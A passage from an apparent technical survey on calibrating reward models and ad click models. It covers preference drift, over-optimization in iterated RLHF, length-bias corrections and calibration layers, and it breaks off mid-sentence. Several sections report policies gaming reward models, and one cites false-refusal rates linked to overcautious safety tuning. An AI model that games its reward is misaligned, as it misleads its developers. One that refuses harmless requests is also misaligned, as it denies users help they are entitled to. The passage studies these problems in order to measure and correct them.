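Nie and colleagues ran a similar test on the reward models for Meta's social chatbots. They trained four preference models between September and December 2024, each on all the labels collected up to its date, and tested every model on four dated batches of pairs. For static pairs, annotators judged the last response in a finished conversation. For interactive pairs, they chatted with a character and compared responses after each turn. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent (guessing would score 50), first for static and then for interactive pairs.

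| Model's last training batch | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

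Within 25 days, the September model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on static pairs and nearly all of it on interactive pairs. Progressive validation would use each model's accuracy on the next batch before training on it, which averages 58% for static pairs and 52% for interactive ones. Once the batches were in the training data, the next models averaged 73% and 65% on them. A team that looked only at the higher figures would badly overestimate how well its reward model judges the next policy's responses.

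The December model got 74.2% of the static December pairs right, while the September model got 57.5%. This comparison on identical data, which the ad engineers also used, suggests that the older model is the problem, not just harder pairs in the later batches. Some of the difference could still come from overlap, if test pairs share conversations or annotators with training pairs from the same batch.

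The September model's accuracy fell at once and then stayed about level, whereas a steady drift in preferences would have lowered it further each month. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch has fairly distinct preference patterns. Old labels did no harm, however. The December model was at least as accurate on the September batch as the September model had been, which they attribute to consistent annotation guidelines. Ad platforms have enough data to discard what is old, but a laboratory with few labels has good reason to keep its old ones.

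These figures are all accuracies, so they don't show whether the model is calibrated. Suppose the September model gave its preferred response an average probability of 72% in every batch. On the static October pairs, where it was right 57% of the time, it would be overconfident by 15 percentage points. But if its score gaps had shrunk until the average probability was 57%, it could still be perfectly calibrated, though less informative. The two cases call for different remedies, because rescaling the scores could fix the overconfidence but can't restore the lost ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

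To distinguish the two cases, a laboratory has to log the following for every labelled pair:

- both scores, from the reward model as it was before training on the pair
- the annotator's choice, and any repeated judgments of the same pair
- the versions of the reward model and of the policies that wrote the responses
- the date and the properties that define slices, such as language, task and response lengths
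- the probability with which the pair was selected for labelling

With this log, dividing the average probability given to the preferred response by the accuracy gives a calibration ratio for pairs. Sorting the pairs by score gap shows whether the errors are at small gaps or large ones. The log costs almost nothing because the laboratory has already paid for the labels.

### Fresh prompts

Nie and colleagues also tested the effect of using fresher prompts in reinforcement learning. They trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and one on prompts from earlier models' traffic. In an A/B test with live users, the fresher prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth (how much active users engage) and 1.6% more breadth (how regularly users engage). The test varied the prompts but not the preference labels, so it doesn't show how much a newer reward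 model would have helped.

The benefit likely arises because each prompt in this system includes the conversation so far, with replies from whichever model was live at the time. Policies copy the style of those replies. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so the reward could not favor them, but the average number of emojis in the policy's responses still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Old prompts can therefore bring old models' habits into training, and monitoring only the reward model would miss this.

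### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Controlled studies of retraining mostly use simulated labels because human labels would cost too much. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators, and smaller reward models train on its labels. The gold model stays fixed, so these studies isolate the shift caused by the policy and leave out any change in users or annotators.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labelling, reward-model training and policy training. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions for the gold model to label. After one round, policies whose KL divergence from the starting model exceeded about 200 had gold scores below zero. This is over-optimization, in which the policy's reward score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure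 stalls or falls. After four rounds, gold scores stayed positive at the same KL divergence. But some over-optimization remained in every design, and for most methods the gains became small after the third round.

Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones, in line with Meta's experience. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was also safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the policy often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, even with a better reward model. A bad reward model therefore has to be detected before the policy has trained on it for long.

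A laboratory can also adapt its old labels to the new policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model on the original pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to write than the original policy was. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the first response and twice as likely to write the second, the pair gets a weight of six. These weights become enormous for long texts, so the paper raises them to a power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014.

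On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, three rounds of this method reached a win rate of 73.6% against reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for standard training. Reweighting may explain only a small part of the gain, because the method also resets the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy after each round. In a separate single-run comparison, the reset alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

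Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they retrained the reward model more often. They suspect the cause was an auxiliary network that estimates expected rewards, because they had to restart it with each new reward model and it was inaccurate at first. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) avoid restarts by making small updates to both the reward model and the policy after every 64 simulated choices. They compared this with training a reward model once and with rebuilding it from scratch after every 25,600 choices. Both ways of updating did much better than training once. Earlier methods with continuous updates had eventually collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Google's click models also learn continuously, so they don't need restarts. The best retraining frequency therefore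 depends partly on what each update disrupts.

Some methods update the reward model without new human labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between training the policy on the reward model's scores and training the reward model on comparisons of the policy's own outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that such joint updating mitigates the shift. This seems too optimistic, since Wolf and colleagues found over-optimization even with fresh labels in every round. Without fresh human labels, a developer also cannot check that the updated reward model still agrees with people.

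*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques of responses and uses an auxiliary reward model to score the critiques. Because the auxiliary model may become miscalibrated as the critiques change, the method updates it on human feedback at every training iteration before using it on the rest of the data. Scoring the human-labelled examples just before each update would provide progressive validation with almost no extra computation.

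### Slices of preference data

Preference data can be sliced by features of the prompt, such as its language or task, or by how the two responses differ, such as in length, in language or in whether they refuse the request. Differences in language mattered for Meta's chatbots. Nie and colleagues found that their model sometimes answered Hindi messages in English or added unrequested translations. Their reward model was biased toward English responses to Hindi prompts, so training had rewarded the fault. The team added examples of the failure to the policy's training data and collected extra preference pairs to correct the reward model. On a set of difficult test cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. Because the team made both changes, we can't tell from these figures how much correcting the reward model contributed.

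Slicing by prompt language alone could easily miss this bias. Suppose that on Hindi prompts, a reward model is right on 70% of pairs where both responses are in the same language. In the other tenth of pairs, one response is in Hindi and one is in English, and the model always wrongly scores the English one higher. Its accuracy across all Hindi prompts is then 63%, which might pass for ordinary variation.

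A difference between two responses, such as length, also gives the pair a meaningful order. For pairs in which one response is much longer, a developer can compare the average predicted probability that the longer one wins with how often people choose it. If the model predicts 62% and people choose the longer response 51% of the time, the calibration ratio is 1.22, and the model overestimates how often people prefer the longer response. Nie and colleagues filter their training pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model can't rely on these features. A team that does this needs an unfiltered sample for monitoring, because the pairs with large differences in length are the ones that reveal a length bias.

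Some style checks need no new labels. The Meta team compares how often lists, emojis and stock phrases appear in chosen and rejected responses, and in responses that pass or fail rejection sampling. Suppose emojis appear in 30% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the human data, but in 45% of the responses the reward model selects and 25% of those it rejects. Then the reward model probably favors emojis more than people do.

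The rate of false refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request, can vary widely with the source of the data. Between the first and fifteenth model generations, it fell from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic. On internal traffic, it exceeded 30% in the fifth and sixth generations and was still about 20% in the fifteenth. Nie and colleagues link the peaks to overcautious safety tuning. These rates measure the policy's behavior, so they don't establish whether the reward model overrates refusals. To test that, a developer would need pairs in which only one response refuses a harmless request.

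Preference pairs can't reveal every error in a slice of the data. Meta's reward model scored long conversations too low, but this bias affected both responses to a prompt equally, so it cancelled out of every comparison. Finding that kind of bias requires comparing the model's average score for each task type with absolute human ratings.

A team that repairs its reward model on every slice it monitors will eventually have no independent test left. *EvoRS* (2026), a method that revises the reward system during policy training, hides its audit categories from the component that designs the rewards, so that component cannot tune the rewards to them. In writing tasks, signs of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score through features unrelated to quality, increased under the comparison methods. They stayed lower under EvoRS and fell further after a revision of the reward system.

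### How many labels a check takes

The standard error of an observed preference rate p from n labels is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, 2,500 labels give a standard error of one percentage point. A two-point gap between the predicted and observed rates is then two standard errors, the usual threshold for telling a real difference from chance. Checking 50 slices this precisely takes 125,000 labels.

Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels:

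| Gap to detect | Labels per slice | Labels for 50 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 5,000 |
| 5 points | 400 | 20,000 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 500,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because with 2,500 labels a true gap of two points crosses the threshold only about half the time. Catching it 80% of the time takes about 4,900 labels. Among 50 perfectly calibrated slices, two or three will cross the threshold by chance. The labels may also go out of date with the next policy. Meta released eight model generations in the nine months after launch, so checking 50 slices for each release, at 2,500 labels per slice, would have taken a million labels.

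An ad platform has enough traffic to check calibration on each slice. Detecting a 2% relative error in a CTR of 5% takes about 190,000 displays, so checking 50 slices separately takes about 9.5 million. Anil and colleagues describe a system that handles billions of queries a day.

### Making labels go further

The simplest way to use fewer labels is to look for large errors first. A laboratory could label 100 pairs in each of the 50 slices, then label 2,500 new pairs in every slice with an apparent gap above five points. If all the slices were well calibrated, about 16 would reach the second stage by chance, and the check would take about 45,000 labels instead of 125,000. A slice with a true gap of ten points would reach the second stage 84% of the time, but one with a gap of two points only about 35%. The second stage needs new labels because slices are selected partly on chance errors in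 the first labels, so reusing those labels would tend to overstate the gaps.

Rare slices also need deliberate sampling. If Hindi role-play makes up 0.5% of traffic, a random sample needs 500,000 pairs to include 2,500 from that slice. Nie and colleagues already control the mix of their annotation data, for example by taking at least 10% of samples from the first turn of a conversation and at most 3% from any one character. A developer can then recover the overall average by weighting each slice's result by its true share of traffic.

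Within a slice, some pairs are more informative than others. Asghari and colleagues add 100 small networks to their reward model that each make a prediction. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and they collect a label for the pair whose predicted outcome varies most among the networks. For a question about sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Combined with continuous updating, this selection matched the win rate of a reward model trained once on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but their experiments stop far short of that.

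When a system always selects the pair the model is most unsure about, the resulting labels are good for training but unsuitable for measuring calibration. Most other pairs have no chance of being selected, so reweighting the labels can't correct for their absence. A laboratory using this method should set aside part of its labelling budget for randomly selected pairs. It can still use disagreement between models to decide which slices to examine first. Scoring unlabelled pairs with two copies of the reward model, as Google does with click models, requires only computation.

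Several labels for the same pair can be more useful than the same number of labels spread over different pairs. In the annotation experiment by Nie and colleagues, training on single labels raised a reward model's accuracy by about one point on a test set with single labels, but by four points on pairs where three annotators agreed. Detecting the larger gain takes about a fourteenth as many pairs. Even if the annotators guessed at random, they would agree on a quarter of the pairs, so each unanimous pair would take at most about 12 labels to obtain, and the total number of labels would still be smaller. Testing on unanimous pairs is therefore an efficient way to detect changes in ranking ability, but a poor way to measure calibration, because these pairs are easier than typical ones.

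A language model can also judge far more pairs than people can, but its judgments may be biased. A small sample with both kinds of labels allows a correction:

estimated human rate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small sample)

Suppose people choose the higher-scored response in 58% of the small sample and the judge does so in 61%. On the large sample the judge's rate is 64%, which suggests the small sample happened to contain slightly too few pairs that favor the higher-scored response. With λ = 0.6, the estimate becomes 59.8%. As long as the small sample is random, a biased judge doesn't bias the result, because its errors affect both of its rates equally.

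This saves more human labels when the judge predicts individual human choices better. The best λ multiplies the number of labels needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's choices and people's. If both choose each side half the time, ρ = 2a − 1, where a is the fraction of the time they agree. The table assumes these even splits and a very large number of machine judgments.

| Agreement between judge and human | Human labels per slice | Human labels for 50 slices |
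|---|---|---|
| No judge | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| 60% | 2,400 | 120,000 |
| 70% | 2,100 | 105,000 |
| 80% | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| 90% | 900 | 45,000 |

A judge saves many labels only when it often agrees with human annotators, and it can't do that for subjective qualities such as how engaging a response is. Meta's reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, and a judge at that level would save 4% of the labels. For questions with clearer answers, such as whether a reply is in the right language, a judge could save most of them. The judge must also be a different model from the reward model under test. A reward model always prefers the response it scores higher, so if it judged its own choices, it would mark every one correct and the correction would add nothing.

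## Correcting scores after training

Suppose monitoring shows that a click model's predictions are 20% too high in one country. Engineers could retrain the model, but that takes time and may move the error elsewhere. Ad platforms therefore often place a small correction step, called a calibration layer, between the model and the auction. It adjusts the predicted probability, sometimes using other information such as the country. McMahan and colleagues used one at Google to correct errors caused by wrong modelling assumptions, weaknesses in the learning algorithm, and features missing at training or serving time. Engineers can also treat the layer's output as a probability, so they can work on the auction without knowing how the model works.

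### Curves that map predictions to probabilities

Google's simplest correction replaces a predicted click-through rate p with γp^κ. The factor γ raises or lowers all predictions, and the exponent κ stretches or compresses the ratios between them. Engineers group logged displays by p, count displays and clicks in each group, and fit γ and κ by Poisson regression, a standard method for modelling counts. Suppose users click 2.4% of the ads with a prediction of 2%, but only 8% of those with a prediction of 10%. The fit gives κ ≈ 0.75 and γ ≈ 0.45, so a prediction of 5% becomes 4.8%.

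A formula with two parameters can't fit a pattern of errors that bends several times. Isotonic regression uses no fixed formula and requires only that a higher raw prediction never gets a lower corrected value. To fit it, engineers sort the displays by prediction, split them into groups and compute each group's CTR. Whenever a group has a lower CTR than the one before it, they merge the two and use their combined CTR. If five equal groups have CTRs of 1.2%, 2.6%, 2.2%, 3.0% and 3.6%, the second and third merge at 2.4%. McMahan and colleagues found that a piecewise-linear version left much less bias than the power function at both ends of the range. However, isotonic regression needs more data than a two-parameter formula, and displays in merged groups can end up with the same corrected value.

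Platt scaling works on the log-odds of a prediction, logit(p) = log(p ÷ (1 − p)):

corrected p = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

The parameter a stretches or compresses the predictions, and b shifts them all in one direction. Temperature scaling is the special case where b = 0, with temperature 1 ÷ a.

A preference reward model's score gap is already a log-odds. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the gap and must turn a 70% chance that the first is preferred into 30%, so the intercept b in Platt scaling must be 0. Platt scaling is therefore equivalent to temperature scaling for preference pairs, and multiplying every score by 0.48, as in the earlier example, is the same as dividing by a temperature of about 2.1. If the gaps are around 0.85, a laboratory can estimate the multiplier with a standard error of 0.05 from 2,500 labelled pairs.

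### A separate curve for each item

A single correction curve can't fix opposite errors at the same prediction. If a model predicts 5% for two ads and users click one 4% of the time and the other 6%, the curve gives both ads the same corrected value because its only input is the prediction.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Probability Matters*, describe AdaCalib, a method that Alibaba deployed in its ad system. It learns a separate curve for each value of a chosen field, such as the item's ID:

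1. For each item, sort its past displays by raw prediction and split them into bins of equal size.
2. Compute the observed response rate and the number of responses in each bin.
3. Feed these statistics to a small neural network that sets the height of the curve at each bin's edge, and connect the heights with straight lines. A training penalty discourages curves that slope downward.
4. Let a second small network choose the number of bins from the amount of data on the item. For conversions (purchases after a click), the choices are 5, 10 and 20.

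Items share the small networks, so an item with little data benefits from what the networks learned on other items. The table gives the average relative error in the response rate of each item or user group, weighted by traffic. Neural Calibration is an earlier method that also uses fields.

| Method | Conversions, Alibaba | Clicks, Alibaba | Clicks, public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.1% | 25.9% | 32.6% |
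| Isotonic regression | 23.3% | 25.4% | 4.3% |
| Neural Calibration | 19.2% | 18.2% | 4.9% |
| AdaCalib | 16.7% | 16.3% | 1.5% |

On Alibaba's click data, which cover 969 items, correcting all scores with a single curve barely helped, which suggests that the errors mostly differed from item to item. On the public data, which have only 13 user groups, isotonic regression removed most of the errors, so they must have been largely in the same direction.

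In a one-week live test against a smoothed form of isotonic regression, AdaCalib raised the conversion rate by 5.05% and the value of goods sold by 5.47%. Better calibration may not account for all of these gains, because AdaCalib also includes an auxiliary network that uses all of an example's features and can improve the ranking. In an offline comparison on conversions, adding that network cut the error from 17.8% to 16.7%.

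### Groups that overlap

Separate curves per item say nothing about countries or devices, and a user can belong to many groups at once. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated on every group in a large collection, including groups that overlap. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, write the condition for every group h and every range of predictions g as

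| average of h(x) × g(f(x)) × (y − f(x)) | ≤ α

where f(x) is the prediction, y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, h(x) is 1 if the example belongs to the group, and g(f(x)) is 1 if its prediction lies in the range. The tolerance α can depend on the group's size.

The original algorithm repeatedly patches the predictions:

1. Divide the predictions into narrow levels.
2. For each combination of a group and a level, compare the average prediction with the observed rate.
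3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift all the predictions in that combination by the difference.
4. Repeat until no combination exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose a model predicts a 7% CTR for everyone, four kinds of display are equally common, and the groups to protect are phone users and new users.

| Display | Observed CTR | Start | Phones patched | New users patched | Phones patched again |
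|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, returning user | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Phone, returning user | 6% | 7% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 6% |
| Laptop, new user | 6% | 7% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Phone, new user | 5% | 7% | 5.5% | 5% | 5% |

The second round of patches fixes new users but makes the average for phones too low, so phones need another patch. The process can't go on forever, because shifting the scores for a combination that holds a share s of the data by its average error d lowers the mean squared error by s × d², and squared error can't fall below zero.

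This gets slow with many groups, and Tax and colleagues report that engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups mattered. MCGrad needs only a list of features. In each round, it uses the features and the current prediction as inputs to boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. A tree can then single out a combination of a group and a prediction level, such as phone users whose predictions exceed 5%. MCGrad adds the trees' output to the log-odds, rescales the result and starts another round. It stops when the log loss on held-out data no longer improves. If the first round doesn't help, MCGrad keeps the original predictions.

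Meta tested MCGrad on 27 live models that already used Platt scaling, and 24 did significantly better with MCGrad. On a second platform with 120 models, it lowered expected calibration error for 86% of them, with a median reduction of 54%. Tax and colleagues don't say how many of these models serve ads. Ranking quality also improved on most models, so MCGrad partly acts as a second model that learns what the first one missed.

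### Undoing the effect of thinned training data

Some miscalibration comes from a known cause, and then no curve fitting is necessary. When clicks or hearts are rare, engineers often train on all the positive examples but only a fraction w of the negative ones. Let q be the true probability for some kind of example. Out of N such examples, thinning leaves qN positives and w(1 − q)N negatives, so a model that fits the thinned data well predicts

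p = q ÷ (q + w(1 − q))

Dividing p by 1 − p gives odds of q ÷ (w(1 − q)), which are the true odds multiplied by 1/w. Solving for q gives the correction that Facebook's engineers published in 2014:

q = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)/w)

In log-odds, this is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = log w.

Users heart about 0.1% of messages, for example, but hearts made up 10% of the training data for Meta's P[Love] model. This raised the odds of a heart from 0.001 to 0.111, so w is about 0.009. The formula is the same whether a team drops negatives or repeats positives, because only the ratio of the two matters. The table converts raw scores to live probabilities.

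| Raw score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports no such correction, only that the model's calibration curves "look reasonable". Those curves probably come from data with extra hearts, since the held-out set has 5,000 conversations and would contain about five hearts at the live rate. The three policies in the A/B test had mean scores of 0.022, 0.026 and 0.029, 22 to 24 times their live heart rates. Corrected scores should average close to the live rate on typical traffic, so these scores look uncorrected, although the choice of prompts could also affect the averages.

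The correction has to come before averaging. If half of all messages score 1% and half score 50%, the corrected probabilities average 0.45%, but correcting the average score of 25.5% gives 0.31%. The correction doesn't change which candidate best-of-4 selection picks on P[Love] alone, but it is essential for forecasting hearts, because the raw baseline scores imply 22,000 hearts per million messages when users give about 1,000.

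Google corrects for thinning during training instead. It keeps every query on which a user clicked at least one ad and a fraction r of the others, and multiplies the loss on displays from those other queries by 1/r. A display kept with probability r then contributes r × (1/r) × loss on average, which is its full loss. The formula with a single w wouldn't work here because the fraction of non-clicks kept depends on whether the query had a click. McMahan and colleagues found that even fairly aggressive thinning hardly reduced accuracy. For P[Love], the same approach would mean weighting each negative example by about 111.

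### What a correction can change in a reward model

These curves are all increasing functions, so they can't change which response to a prompt scores highest, even with a separate curve for each task type or prompt language. Separate curves can still put scores from different tasks on a similar scale, so that a single KL coefficient β works for all of them. A correction can change which response scores highest only if it uses a property of the response, such as its length or the language it is written in.

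Correcting the probabilities for pairs can also produce values that no set of scores could generate. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. A curve that maps a gap of 1 to 0.4 and a gap of 2 to 1.2 may describe people's choices well, but no three scores have gaps of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. The curve is fine for deciding when to ask a person, but reinforcement learning needs one score per response. Multicalibration on pairs has the same problem whenever it uses features of both responses. It also needs labels for every combination of group and level. In each combination, 400 pairs are enough to detect an error of five percentage points, so 20 task types and five levels would require 40,000 labels.

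### Subtracting a length bias

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) corrects scores for length without new labels. The method assumes that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the response's length. To estimate the bias at a given length, it fits a line to the scores of responses of similar length, weighting the closest ones most, and takes the line's value at that length. It repeats the fit with less weight on outliers, then subtracts the fitted value from the score.

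Suppose a 300-word response scores 2.0 and a 100-word response scores 1.6, and the fitted average scores at those lengths are 1.5 and 0.9. Subtracting these averages gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.7, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

On RewardBench, the best variant of the correction raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.1 points. When Huang and colleagues used corrected scores to choose training pairs for two language models, their length-adjusted win rates were about 9.5 and 7 points higher than with uncorrected scores. Correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

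The weak point is the assumption that length is unrelated to quality. Some questions need long answers, and people somewhat prefer longer ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore compares reward models with human preferences instead of aiming for no length effect. It retrains the models on added examples that vary one property at a time. This reduced their skew toward longer responses from 60% to 45%, compared with 34% for humans. Their skew toward jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure of 21%.

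Removing the length trend across all responses can also miss length bias among responses to the same prompt, which is the bias that matters for best-of-n. Scores are not comparable across prompts, so prompts that call for long answers may get higher or lower scores for reasons unrelated to any preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested Huang and colleagues' correction on 64 candidate responses per prompt. With all prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within a single prompt, however, such a correction can leave the dependence on length in place or even overcorrect it. Mechanistic reward shaping, the method the paper proposes, brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero. A simpler remedy would be to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve.

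A small leftover trend can have a large effect once a policy trains on the scores. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) turns the score of a critic, a network that estimates how well a response will do, into a reward for reasoning problems. The raw score favored short answers, and training without a length correction shortened responses by 35%. Training with the full correction lengthened them by 34%, up to the length limit set for training. After the correction, the score still fell with length among correct answers (correlation −0.26) and rose with length among incorrect ones (+0.22), which the overall trend did not show.

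Penalizing length can also move the optimization pressure to a different property. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. Responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Other length corrections might not have this side effect, since a fixed penalty is cruder than a fitted curve, but a laboratory should still measure more than length after applying one.

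### Calibrated judges as rewards

When an answer is either right or wrong, labels for single responses can determine both the scale and the level of a score. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) use such labels to calibrate a reward for mathematics. Their judge, a language model with about 26 billion parameters, reads a problem and a response and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They average its output over both orders of the two options, "correct" and "incorrect", then apply Platt scaling with a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which lowers a raw 50% to 36%. They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and kept them fixed during training.

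The policy, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps of GRPO with 256 responses per step. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so their scale matters. Checked against the answer key, the judge's rewards for all 25,600 responses had an ECE of 0.074. The reward–truth gap, which is the average reward minus the share of correct answers, stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 throughout. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge would have pushed the gap upward. For comparison, Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the ordinary output probabilities of the judge's underlying language model on the same 1,024 answers. Those probabilities had an ECE of 0.141 and a gap between −0.09 and −0.13.

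The table shows the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random rewards | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated reward did as well as the answer key, but its lead over the ordinary judge could be due to chance (p = 0.16). In 57% of the groups of eight responses, all the answers were right or all were wrong, so better judgments made little difference there. Each reward also had only one training run. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that better calibration produces a better policy, though it is good evidence that calibration can last through 100 steps of training.

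Training on the answer key also lengthened responses, from 837 to 1,049 tokens on average. Longer reasoning was associated with more correct answers on these problems, so a correction that removed every link between length and reward could have limited the policy's improvement.

The calibration failed when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly got wrong. The judge gave answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% were. In the calibration sample, 36% of answers were correct. The judge was overconfident on the hard problems and slightly underconfident on the full problem set, where the policy was right much more than 36% of the time. A change in the share of correct answers would produce this pattern. If nothing else changed, the method for thinned data would apply. It would multiply the odds by (0.17/0.83) ÷ (0.36/0.64),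 or 0.36, which turns a prediction of 50% into 27%.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting on about 100 labelled hard answers. They didn't try this on the hard problems, but on programming tasks it reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. The correction fitted on mathematics also improved the judge's calibration in four other domains without new labels. The same procedure made the ordinary judge's calibration worse in all four, so whether a correction carries over depends on the model being corrected.

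*Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) studies a different feedback loop, in which an agent chooses among 11 strategies, such as reasoning step by step, and an evaluator compares the agent's response with one from a fixed baseline strategy. In the standard version, a win raises the chosen strategy's weight by 8% and a loss lowers it by 4%. In the calibrated version, the evaluator states a probability c that the agent's response is better, and the weight changes by 0.08 × (2c − 1), so a judgment of 50% has no effect. About 31% of the judgments were between 40% and 60%.

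Liu measures how far strategies learned on one kind of task distort those learned on another. Compared with the standard version, the calibrated version reduced this distortion by 20% in one direction and 49% in the other. The reductions were 14% and 21% when the standard version counted wins and losses equally. These results are weak evidence because the experiment had only five runs, the paper gives conflicting accounts of the models and the effect size, and the isotonic regression used just ten recent judgments. The new rule also adds to a strategy's weight instead of multiplying it, so the size of the steps changed along with the use of probabilities. For example, a fully confident win raises a weight of 0.09 by 89% instead of 8%.

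### When a correction stops being valid

A calibration curve records how often responses with a given score turned out well in the sample used to fit it. It remains valid for a new policy if responses with the same score still turn out well equally often, even if the policy produces more high-scoring responses. The curve fails if responses that score 2 used to be clear explanations and are now often rows of emojis. It can also fail if scores fall outside the sample's range, because it must then extrapolate. Retraining the reward model makes the old curve obsolete. Even a valid curve gives only the average outcome at each score, so it can still overrate the winner of best-of-n.

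A length correction can also fail on new responses, because the length trend depends on the sample as well as the reward model. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 per 100 words up to 300 words and then level off. If a developer fits a straight line to old responses of up to 300 words and the new policy writes 600 words, the correction keeps subtracting 0.5 per 100 words beyond 300 words, where there is no further bias to remove. The policy then gains reward by cutting useful text.

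Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test sample can reliably distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in the sample, because the difference appears only in the responses the policy learns to write. They reviewed 30 published methods and found none reported with the evidence needed to tell these cases apart. They recommend using the corrected reward for best-of-n sampling or training with at least two starting policies, then measuring changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness.

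Ad systems have a milder form of this problem. Correcting a prediction changes which ads win, which changes the data for the next correction. McMahan and colleagues note that, because of this feedback loop, calibration can't be guaranteed in theory without strong additional assumptions. Tax and colleagues also warn that MCGrad can make predictions worse after the data change, because its safeguard relies on held-out examples from before the change. Ad platforms can limit the damage by refitting often. In the AdaCalib experiment on clicks, the correction was fitted to data up to the sixth day and tested on the seventh. A laboratory can do something similar. During each round of training, it can label a random sample of the current policy's responses and refit the curve when the errors at any score are larger than chance would explain.

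## Why the highest-scored items are overestimated

A model can estimate every ad's CTR correctly on average and still overestimate the ads the system selects. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two ads, each with a true CTR of 50%. The model independently estimates each CTR as 40% or 60%, with equal probability, and the system selects the ad with the higher estimate. That estimate is 60% unless both estimates are 40%, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is therefore 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, but users click the selected ad only 50% of the time.

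The overestimation of the highest-scored items is called maximization bias. An item can score highest because it is good or because its estimate is too high, so overestimates are more common among the selected items than among all items. Economists call a similar effect the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same object, the winner is often the one who overestimated it most. Fan and colleagues study companies that choose among many advertisers' ads and bid for space on other firms' pages. These companies calculate their bids from predicted click-through rates, so overestimating the rates of the selected ads can make advertisers pay too much.

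The model in the example is unbiased for each ad, but it isn't calibrated, because users click ads with a 60% prediction only 50% of the time. A correction curve fitted to a random sample of all candidates would map both predictions to 50% and remove the overestimation. Ad companies rarely have such a sample, since they get click labels only for ads that won earlier auctions.

### Shrinking predictions toward the mean

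Fan and colleagues derive the size of the bias for logistic regression and similar models, including the last layer of a typical neural click model. Suppose a company ranks its candidates by predicted log-odds and selects a top fraction. If the log-odds are normally distributed and the function that turns them into probabilities is close to linear, the main term of the theorem becomes

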